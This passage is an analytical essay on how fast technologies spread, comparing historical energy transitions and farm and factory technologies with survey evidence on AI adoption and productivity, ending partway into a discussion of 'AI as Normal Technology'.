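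Whether 5 percent is small is partly a matter of taste, but the definition of "technique" matters more. Electrification included turbines, transmission lines, motors and new factory layouts, each of which would look minor on its own. Similarly, an economist will find that speech recognition, translation and code-writing don't transform the economy if each counts as a separate technique, but might find that AI does if they are counted together.

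### Which techniques will not disappoint?

Edgerton makes a strong case that most heralded techniques fall short of their promises. But he supports it with examples and doesn't count all the techniques that people once called revolutionary, so the actual failure rate is unknown. Contrarian examples are as easy to select as exciting ones, and a review in Strange Horizons compared his way of arguing to that of futurist pundits, "only time-reversed".

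Even a well-measured failure rate would have limited use. If 3 of every 100 heralded techniques transformed the economy, someone who dismissed all 100 would be right 97 times but miss every one that mattered. Viscount Ridley came close to this point in 2017, when he asked Edgerton whether Britain had trained too many nuclear engineers in the 1960s or had missed the integrated circuit. Edgerton answered the question about overinvestment but not the one about what Britain missed. A generally sympathetic review of *The Shock of the Old* in the London Review of Books defends hype on related grounds, arguing that a project cannot succeed if everybody overlooks it, though it may fail even with adequate support.

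His own approach offers a way to separate the cases by looking at what people use and what they would use otherwise. In 2017 few people knowingly used AI for their work, and a general suspicion of new techniques was a reasonable starting point. Hundreds of millions now use chatbots, so AI no longer belongs with the many inventions that nobody took up. It is still uncertain how much better a chatbot is than a search engine, a template or a colleague, and a long list of failed predictions does little to settle that question.

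### Old techniques beside large effects

The history of the horse suggests that old technologies can survive even when new ones change a great deal. Steam engines increased the demand for horses, according to *The Age of the Horse* in the London Review of Books. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1910, to nearly 27.5 million, almost twice as fast as the human population. Railways changed the country profoundly, but they also brought far more goods to stations, and horses had to haul those goods the rest of the way. Coal and wood have persisted in a similar way beside newer fuels.

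By 1910, the number of horses had grown alongside the railways for seventy years. Within another decade or two, lorries and tractors were replacing horses in the hauling and ploughing that trains had left to animals, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. Jobs that have so far grown alongside computers may keep growing or may decline as horses did, depending on whether AI systems can take over the tasks that computers left to people.

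Some technologies also have large effects with hardly any use. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in August 1945, yet governments have planned their wars and alliances around them ever since. Edgerton's approach, which judges technologies by their use, suits most of AI's likely economic effects, because these require millions of users. It is much less informative about military AI, where a few governments could change the behaviour of all the others merely by possessing a system.

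## How long energy transitions take

Coal and firewood, like horses, stayed in use long after newer rivals appeared. That makes it hard to say when one energy source has taken over from another, and scholars disagree about how to measure it. The most influential rule comes from Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist at the University of Manitoba, who counts the years a fuel takes to grow from 5 percent of the world's energy supply to larger shares. An energy transition in this sense is a large change in shares, so a fuel's share can fall while people burn more of it every year.

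Smil's 2014 article *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, in Scientific American, gives these figures.

| Fuel | Reached 5% of world supply | Years from 5% to 25% | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 1840 | 35 | half of world supply by 1900 |
| Oil | 1915 | 40 | overtook coal in 1964 |
| Natural gas | about 1930 | 55 | still below a third in 2014 |

Smil found the similar pace remarkable because the fuels needed different production methods, distribution channels and engines. He acknowledged that three transitions could not determine the speed of a fourth, but he still expected any new source to need 50 to 75 years to gain a large share of the world market. He saw no technical or financial reason why renewables would rise faster.

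### Why fuels change slowly

Much of the delay comes from equipment that lasts for decades. Smil calculated that China spent half a trillion dollars on new coal power stations between 2001 and 2010 and expected to run them for at least thirty years. He valued the world's mines, wells, pipelines, refineries and filling stations at $20 trillion or more, and argued that nobody would abandon them even if renewable energy were free. Taken literally, that is too strong. By the reasoning of the factory owner who kept his belts, free electricity would close coal stations quickly, because even a paid-off station has to buy coal. But cheap electricity still needs new power lines, and drivers can't use it until they replace their petrol cars.

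The scale of energy use also affects how long a transition takes. In 2012 the world used about 450 exajoules of fossil energy, 20 times as much as in the 1890s, when coal was overtaking wood. A new source must therefore produce far more today to reach the same share, and total energy use keeps growing. In *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher at Aarhus and Sussex universities, notes that American hydroelectric capacity tripled between 1949 and 1964, yet hydropower's share of supply fell from 32 to 16 percent because other sources grew faster.

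### What to count, and from when

Sovacool thinks the usual view that energy transitions are slow is only half right. His article *How long will it take?*, published earlier in 2016, started a dispute by comparing that view with recent data. He measured how many years ten fast transitions each took to go from 1 to 25 percent of their market. Five of them show the range of times.

| Case | Years from 1% to 25% | What helped |
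|---|---|---|
| Oil in Kuwait, from 1946 | 2 | a giant oilfield and a tiny population |
| Gas stoves in Indonesia, from 2007 | 3 | free stoves and a cut in kerosene subsidies |
| Natural gas in the Netherlands, from 1959 | 10 | a giant gas field and a state plan to close coal mines |
| Nuclear electricity in France, from 1974 | 11 | one state utility that built standard reactors |
| Air conditioning in the United States, from 1947 | 16 | cheap window units |

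France built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 4 percent in 1970 to almost 40 percent in 1982. Gas rose from 5 percent of Dutch energy in late 1965 to half in 1971. Sovacool points out that his ten cases together affected almost a billion people, but stove programmes in China and Indonesia account for more than four-fifths of them.

Sovacool concluded that the apparent speed of a transition often depends on "what or when one counts". Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but most of the rise came between 1900 and 1925, when its share went from 2.4 to 24 percent. Brazil's switch to cars that run on petrol or ethanol took one year if counted from the start of the government's incentives, or more than eighty if counted from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. A historian of AI would have the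 same difficulty in choosing whether to start counting from the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), who study how technologies spread, gave the sharpest reply in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*. They objected that Sovacool had measured transitions only up to a 25 percent market share, while most historical studies measure up to 50 percent, and they doubled his durations to make them comparable.

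The doubling overcorrects. Grubler and his co-authors assume that a technology's share follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. On such a curve, the time needed to go from share *a* to share *b* is

[ln(*b*/(1−*b*)) − ln(*a*/(1−*a*))] / *k*,

where *k* sets the steepness. Growth from 1 to 25 percent takes 3.5/*k* years, and growth from 1 to 50 percent takes 4.6/*k*, which is about a third longer. The step from 25 to 50 percent is quick because it falls on the steep part of the curve. With this smaller correction, the cases that the three critics accept as comparable took between 4 and 21 years instead of the 6 to 32 they calculated. Western European economies took between 47 and 69 years over their twentieth-century transitions, so the fast cases were very fast on either reckoning.

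The other objections carry more weight. Sovacool counted Brazil's new cars, 90 percent of which could burn ethanol by 2009. Only 40 percent of all cars on Brazilian roads could do so in 2010. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to all new cars within a year of the rule that required them, but the whole fleet took twenty years to change. Forecasters make a similar mistake if they treat a firm's latest software purchases as a measure of how its staff work.

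Many fast cases also leave out the long early period when engineers were still making a technology work. For 16 energy technologies, that period lasted 22 years on average, from first regular sales to adoption by 2.5 percent of potential users. Countries that adopt a technology later skip most of it, as France did by basing its reactors on an American design. Researchers also tend to write about successes. India ran stove programmes too, but they did not bring rapid change as China's and Indonesia's did.

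The amount that has to change at once explains much of the remaining difference in speed. New locomotives replaced steam engines on existing railways in about 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, measured by the time they took to rise from 10 to 90 percent of traffic. Upgrading the track took 26 or 27 years. Building the American railway network took 54 years, and building all of a country's transport networks took about 80 in both countries. The two countries had very different political systems, so the similar figures suggest that the technical system set much of the pace. Grubler and colleagues also cite older studies of how long industrial innovations took to spread, from 2 years for tin cans in American breweries to 52 years for electric humidity gauges in British weaving. Upfront cost, expected profit and the type of industry explained most of the differences in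 speed.

Roger Fouquet, an economic historian, has assembled the longest series, which covers heating, lighting, transport and power separately in Britain from 1500 to 1920. Sovacool reports that, in Fouquet's figures, a new energy source took more than a century on average to develop and then nearly fifty years to spread. Homes took more than 200 years to move from wood to coal, according to Chatham House. Fouquet (2016) found in *Historical energy transitions* that the fastest change in any one sector took thirty years, and that changes across all sectors took much longer.

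Fouquet argues that people switched mainly for economic reasons, when the new source made heat or light cheaper or better. *The slow search for solutions* (Fouquet, 2010) stresses the small group of buyers who would pay extra for better heat or light while engineers improved the new source. Declining industries could slow the change. Smil noted in a 2020 essay for the Johnson Shoyama Graduate School of Public Policy that neither shortages nor technical needs, the usual motives, are driving the move away from fossil fuels. AI is more like the older transitions, because firms that buy it expect to benefit from it themselves.

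### Do new sources replace old ones?

Smil, Sovacool and their critics mostly compare market shares. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz thinks shares hide what matters. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that each new energy source added to the older ones and often increased demand for them. Coal mines, for instance, needed timber to hold up their tunnels, and in some years of the early twentieth century British mines used more wood for this than England had burned as fuel in the 1750s. The book attacks the familiar story, which Adam Tooze sets out in his London Review of Books review, that muscle, wind and water gave way to coal, coal gave way to oil and gas, and renewables come next.

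World coal output supports him. Coal's share of the world's fuel peaked at about 55 percent in the 1910s, and people now think of the twentieth century as the age of oil. But coal output rose from 1 billion tonnes in 1910 to 4.7 billion in 2000 and about 7.9 billion in 2015 (Smil 2017, *Energy and Civilization*). Smil is now blunter than he was in 2014. In Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, an account of a webinar on AI and energy, he says the world has never had an energy transition.

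Fressoz also has a political target, which Bickhardt (2025), in *The Accumulation of Energies*, describes as the habit of promising a transition and then postponing it. One of the harsher responses, *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calls his claims ahistorical and his pessimism unwarranted. Age of Transformation's *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"* accepts that older fuels survived but attributes this to newer technologies that made extraction more efficient. It argues that a system built on renewables would change how economies produce and use materials, so the past is a poor guide.

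The critics are right that accumulation is a pattern and not a law. Ontario generated a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none by 2014, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. Both relied partly on other fossil fuels, and world coal use kept rising, so these cases don't refute Fressoz. But they show that a country can retire an old source when its government insists and a substitute does the same job. Fressoz's argument is strongest where the new technology needs the old one to run, as coal mines needed timber. Most factories use coal-fired electricity to make solar panels, but the panels then run for decades without it.

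### How forecasters missed solar power

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and in 2024 alone it added close to 600 gigawatts. The IEA describes these projections as scenarios based on the policies governments have announced. It raised them repeatedly, but they were still too low.

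Academic modellers also underestimated solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall during the 2010s with what happened. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of less than a quarter, while the actual rate implies a fall of 80 percent. According to Sovacool, Peter Lund estimated in 2010 that 2050 was the earliest solar could supply 15 percent of the world's electricity. Solar panels supplied about 1 percent in 2015 and 7 percent in 2024, and their output doubled between 2021 and 2024. If it keeps doubling every three years, they will pass 15 percent before 2030.

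A few people expected solar to grow quickly. Chris Goodall, a British writer on energy, argued in Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) that the belief in fifty-year transitions came almost entirely from Smil's work and that a transition to solar could be much faster. But optimists have a poor record too. In 1976 Amory Lovins expected a third of America's energy to come from small renewable sources by 2000, yet all renewables together supplied only 9 percent in 2011. Solar hasn't disproved Smil's main forecast yet, either. Most of the world's energy use isn't electricity, fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the total, and solar hasn't reached 5 percent of all energy, the share from which he measures a transition. His claim that renewables were rising no faster than older fuels does look wrong for solar electricity. He had said cheap storage might speed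 the change, and battery prices have since fallen by more than 80 percent.

Unit size may be the main reason forecasters misjudged solar. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared small, mass-produced energy technologies such as solar panels with large ones such as nuclear power stations. The small ones generally spread faster and became cheaper more quickly. A manufacturer that makes millions of panels can correct its mistakes in the next batch, whereas a reactor builder may wait ten years for another try. Solar modules have become roughly 20 percent cheaper each time total production has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent. A household can also buy a few panels at little risk and without its neighbours' agreement.

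This evidence is a correlation, and small products are often simpler and easier to license, which would speed their adoption regardless of size. French reactors show that a determined state can build large units fast. Still, the finding fits Sovacool's list, in which stoves, lamps and air conditioners spread quickly, and the older finding that a low upfront cost speeds adoption.

### Where AI falls

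A trained AI model is a file, and a company can copy it to another data centre at almost no cost. Most users reach it through phones and computers they already own. In the railway comparison, AI software is like a new locomotive on existing track, and it needs even less investment from the buyer. But each answer requires chips and electricity. Chips are small and factories make them in large numbers, while the buildings that house them, and especially the power lines and turbines that supply them, are closer to the equipment Smil writes about. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries.

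According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled their capacity in 18 months. Electricity use by all data centres grew 17 percent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and the IEA expects it to reach about 950 in 2030, roughly 3 percent of world demand. The IEA thinks faster growth before then has become less likely, even though the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and plan to spend much more in 2026. Grid connections are slow, gas turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

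Some developers are trying to avoid the wait by building gas power stations beside their data centres. The IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, a site must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand requires, and that such plants may supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Turbines are scarce, so this may not save time. It would also add a new use for gas, much as Fressoz would expect.

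These limits affect some uses of AI more than others. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now, so electricity is not a serious obstacle to the spread of ordinary chatbots. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. But the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a request that now uses a thousand times as much energy as a simple query would, within three years, use no more than a simple query does today. Power supply looks more likely to delay the heaviest uses by a few years than to slow AI to the pace at which coal or oil spread.

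The world can also produce the electricity. Solar panels alone generated about 470 terawatt-hours more in 2024 than in 2023, as much as data centres' annual consumption is expected to grow between 2025 and 2030. The difficulty is delivering electricity day and night to the few regions where companies want to build. A shortage there could decide which firms and countries get the most capable systems first, even if it hardly affects the world total.

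Energy scholars who discuss AI mostly treat it as a new source of demand. Simon Pirani (2025), who has written a history of fossil fuel consumption, says in his review of Fressoz that AI is helping to push up energy use. Laura Cozzi, an energy modeller at the IEA, said on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that AI may be for this century what electricity was for the last, but that it has arrived after years of underinvestment in grids.

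Smil is more sceptical. According to Fundación Bankinter, he cited forecasts that the United States will need about 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, roughly the constant consumption of fifty cities of a million people. He argued that small nuclear reactors of 50 megawatts could not fill the gap, since the country would need a thousand of them and no Western country yet runs one commercially. He also expects a significant part of the forecast demand to be hype, as he thinks happened with personal computers and the internet, and he warns against extending today's growth in a straight line. His doubts about reactors rest on construction times, which he knows well, but his view of demand is a guess about what people will find AI useful for, and the history of fuels is little help in predicting that.

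## How fast technologies spread, from tractors to chatbots

The logistic curve that Grubler and his colleagues applied to fuels and locomotives also describes how farmers, households and firms take up new products. If *F* is the share of potential users who have adopted a product by year *t*, and *m* is the year when half of them have, then

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*))).

The formula follows from the assumption that *F* grows at a rate of *bF*(1 − *F*), where the constant *b* sets the pace. The number of new users therefore depends on how many people already have the product and how many don't. Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and again at the end, when few people are left to learn.

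Rearranging the formula gives ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)) = *b*(*t* − *m*). The left side equals −ln 9 when *F* is 10 percent and ln 9 when *F* is 90 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/*b* years, or about 4.4/*b*. If *b* is 0.15 a year, this takes about 29 years. Electric motors spread through American factories at about this pace between 1899 and 1919.

### Seeds and tractors

The classic economic study of adoption is about hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began buying in large amounts in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with it in each region. In Iowa that share rose from about 10 to about 90 percent in four years, which implies a logistic growth rate *b* of roughly 1 per year. In the South it started to rise later, grew more slowly and levelled off lower.

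Griliches thought profit explained most of these differences. Seed companies had to breed separate varieties for each region and began where they could sell the most, so many southern farmers were late because nobody had offered them a suitable seed. Once they could buy it, farmers switched faster where it added more to their income per acre. Information mattered too. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, who interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities for a 1943 article, found that most had heard of the seed years before they planted it. Salesmen usually told them about it, but their neighbours' harvests persuaded them.

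Tractors spread about ten times more slowly. Fewer than 4 percent of American farms had one in 1920 and only about 23 percent in 1940, so *b* was about 0.1. Farmers could try a new seed on one small plot, but they had to buy a whole tractor. A tractor also cost as much on 50 acres as on 500, so large farms bought first, and each improvement or price cut made tractors worthwhile on somewhat smaller ones. Because most farms are of middling size, this can produce an S-shaped curve even if every farmer is fully informed. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reproduced the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960 with a model in which fully informed farmers buy as soon as a tractor is worthwhile. Early tractors were poor and farm labour was cheap until the Second World War, so many farmers were right to wait.

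Different causes can produce the same S-shaped adoption curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Lack of information and high prices are weak explanations for why some people adopt chatbots later than others, because nearly everyone has heard of chatbots and can try one free. How much each person gains from using one, and how much effort it takes to learn how, probably matter more.

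### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

Old records rarely give the number of people who used a technology, but they do give quantities such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its telephones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) uses such quantities to study 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies came from fields such as transport, telecommunications, computing, health care and steel, according to *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008), a note on an early draft of the paper.

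Comin and Hobijn assumed that, after allowing for income differences, a technology's growth follows much the same curve in every country but starts later in some than in others. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from how far that country's curve was shifted later in time. The average lag was 45 years. It fell by roughly four years for each decade later that a technology was invented, from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet.

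Some of this shortening may come from gaps in the records. If the data end thirty years after an invention, no country can show a lag of more than thirty years, and countries that still lack the technology are missing from the average. But lags also shortened among nineteenth-century inventions, for which the records are long enough to avoid this problem. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

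The same three economists found that the logistic curve doesn't fit when they measure how intensively people use a technology. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100 percent, but the number of calls has no such limit. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separated when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Late arrival shifts a country's usage curve sideways, and less intensive use shifts it down. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and its widening in the twentieth to less intensive use.

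By adoption lag alone, AI would be among the fastest-spreading technologies ever. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, excluding a few countries such as China and Russia. The differences that matter for AI are therefore likely to be in how deeply people use it, and these already appear within countries and within single occupations.

### How many people and firms use AI

The most useful American series comes from Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed about 5,000 working-age adults each quarter since August 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6 percent that summer to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. About 45 percent of workers now use it for their jobs.

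To compare the technologies, the three economists copied the wording of government questions about computers from 1984 to 2003 and measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that, by their first estimate, nearly 40 percent of working-age adults had used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the personal computer after three. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) reports that generative AI's lead over the personal computer was smaller at work than overall. That fits the history of electrification, since people can use a chatbot at home without asking a manager or changing anybody else's routine.

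AI adoption is harder to measure among firms. The US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only for its accounts could truthfully answer no, so the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* records 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 24.6 percent by early October 2026. The jump between the two series comes from the change in wording.

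Large businesses are more likely than small ones to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3 percent of those with fewer than five. He also found that the Bureau had changed its question again, under an executive order from President Trump, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that nobody has shown the new name caused the increase.

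Other estimates of AI use are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. One found that about 18 percent of firms used AI, another found that 41 percent of workers did, and a survey of senior executives gave a still higher figure. All three can be right. The 18 percent is the Census Bureau's headline figure, which counts a shop with two employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each. When Census researchers weighted firms by employment, the figure rose to 32 percent, according to *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a summary from The Culled Criterion produced with AI assistance.

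Some AI adoption figures cover unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but this index uses spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, and misses free tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of small firms in a survey used AI and 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, but these firms had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme.

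Europeans are not far behind Americans. The European Central Bank found that 44 percent of euro-area workers used AI for work at least weekly in August 2026, according to the Greek magazine InfoCom (2026, *ΕΚΤ*), and about 18 percent used it daily, according to the newspaper Τα Νέα (2026, *Έρευνα ΕΚΤ για ΑΙ*). The workers expected, on average, that 46 percent of people in their industry would be using AI in five years, so they seem to underestimate how many already do.

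### How deeply they use it

Most of these users still do most of their work without AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers about up to ten typical tasks of their occupation. More than 20 percent of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only about one in six. Use ranged from 5 percent of animal caretakers to 87 percent of computer research scientists. Among individual tasks, the highest share was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

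The economists call this adoption "widespread but shallow". Use varies even among people who do nearly identical work. Workers who had used generative AI for longer used it for more tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes a one-time effort that then helps with other tasks. If so, use should deepen as today's beginners gain experience. But people who like new tools may start earlier and use them more, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

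Hours of use are a stricter measure of adoption than whether people use a technology at all. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of all American work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of workers who had used it in the past week grew from 28.2 to 39.2 percent over about the same period, so most of the extra hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues likewise found that weekly hours per user at work stayed flat. Similarly, The Decoder reported from OpenAI's own data that messages on ChatGPT Enterprise grew eightfold after November 2024, but OpenAI said the average worker sent only about 30 percent more.

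A logistic curve drawn through the first and latest figures in each series allows a rough comparison with older technologies.

| What spread | *b* per year | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, 1930s | about 1 | 4 |
| AI among US firms, 2023–26 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Generative AI among US adults, 2024–26 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Generative AI in US work hours, 2024–26 | just under 0.3 | about 16 |
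| Electric motors in US factories, 1899–1919 | 0.15 | 29 |
| Tractors on US farms, 1920–40 | 0.1 | 42 |

The AI rows use only two or three years of data and assume that use will eventually reach 100 percent, which it may not. Both versions of the Census question give a *b* of about 0.5, which is somewhat reassuring. Work hours are the closest counterpart to the electric motor's share of factory power. By that measure, AI is about where motors were in 1900 and is spreading nearly twice as fast.

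### Record speed or slow spread

People draw opposite conclusions from these figures. The polling firm Verasight found that 64 percent of American adults had used AI in the month before its survey in the winter of 2025–26. It called this the steepest adoption curve on record for a major consumer technology, with AI spreading about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed.

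Adoption figures for different technologies count different things. A family that adopted television in the 1950s had to buy an expensive set, whereas someone who asked a free chatbot one question in the past month counts as an AI user. An IBM personal computer cost about $1,600 in 1981, over $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT runs on devices that people already own, so its rapid spread partly reflects forty years of earlier spending. The starting date also matters, as it does with fuels. Counting from the transformer in 2017, rather than ChatGPT's release in 2022, adds five years.

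Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that a company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people long before many of them use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. That share rose sharply when OpenAI introduced automatic model selection with GPT-5. Part of the obstacle had been a confusing menu, which a company can fix much faster than an employer can retrain its staff.

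They also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far ahead of Facebook, Netflix and others. The comparison favours ChatGPT because social networks are of little use until one's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. The chart also stops before ChatGPT's growth slowed. The survey data support the view that growth was fastest at the start. On the logistic curve for American adults, use would have passed 10 percent in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed, so actual use must have risen quickly at first and more slowly since. Use has still grown a great deal. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 900 million in February 2026, about 50 million of whom paid.

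Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling that AI is a tidal wave to a bias that makes every current change seem the largest. They now think the feeling has a real cause. Most households came to the internet over several years, as computers became cheaper and people got some practice at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone on the same day, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

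Frequency of use gives some support to both camps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. It also notes that surveys of use at work disagree, with one team reporting a decline. The number of people who use AI has grown unusually fast by historical standards, while the amount of work they do with it has grown less remarkably.

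### From use to results

Americans' estimates of the time they save at work by using AI rose from 1.6 percent of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in mid-2026. If they turned all of the additional time saved into extra output, it would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is twice what Jorgenson and Stiroh calculated for computers in the early 1990s, but it would be hard to detect in national statistics because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year.

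People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a Californian group that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but checking their output still takes time. InfoCom reported that this was the most common reason given by euro-area workers who got no more done with AI. Fortune (2026) also reported that AI tools increased the time workers spent on some tasks by as much as 346 percent.

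Programming shows most clearly how activity turns into output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only about 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September. A bottleneck would produce roughly this result. If writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and approval take as long as before, the whole job takes about 77 percent of the former time. A team can then release 30 percent more.

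Downloads may understate the benefit because firms also write software for their own use, which nobody downloads from a public site. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*.

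In the same survey, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent in a year. But only 37 percent reported any gain in operating profit from AI, about the same share as the year before. These answers are informed guesses at best, because a manager can rarely isolate the effect of one tool on a company's profit.

Wider surveys of firms find even smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves did so for about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than half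 a point a year. Tabarrok notes a similar result for jobs at American firms. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and cuts.

Defenders of AI can answer that firms are still in the early part of the J-curve, when they pay for reorganisation that official figures don't count as investment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), supports this for an older kind of AI, using Census records on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI, such as systems that inspect parts with cameras, at first became about 1.3 percentage points less productive than similar factories. The estimated loss was far larger after adjusting for the tendency of firms best placed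 to benefit to adopt first. Old firms lost the most. Early adopters later grew faster than their rivals, though the comparison may leave out any that had closed by then.

Chatbots have not yet produced a clear dip in productivity. If most firms were in the middle of a costly reorganisation, many executives should report lower productivity, but nine in ten report no change. More likely, most firms have bought the tools and left the work as it was, much as the first electrified factories kept their shafts and belts.

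## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their theory of AI's future on this gap between buying a tool and changing the work. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, because people and institutions decided how to use those too. They mean the phrase as a description of today's AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

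A normal technology can still be very powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might one day automate every task people do today. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, they admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal" because Narayanan himself foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions.

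### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay splits the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption by individuals, and later adaptation by organisations and law. The last two together make up diffusion. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and speed limits for each stage.

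| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Systems can often do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
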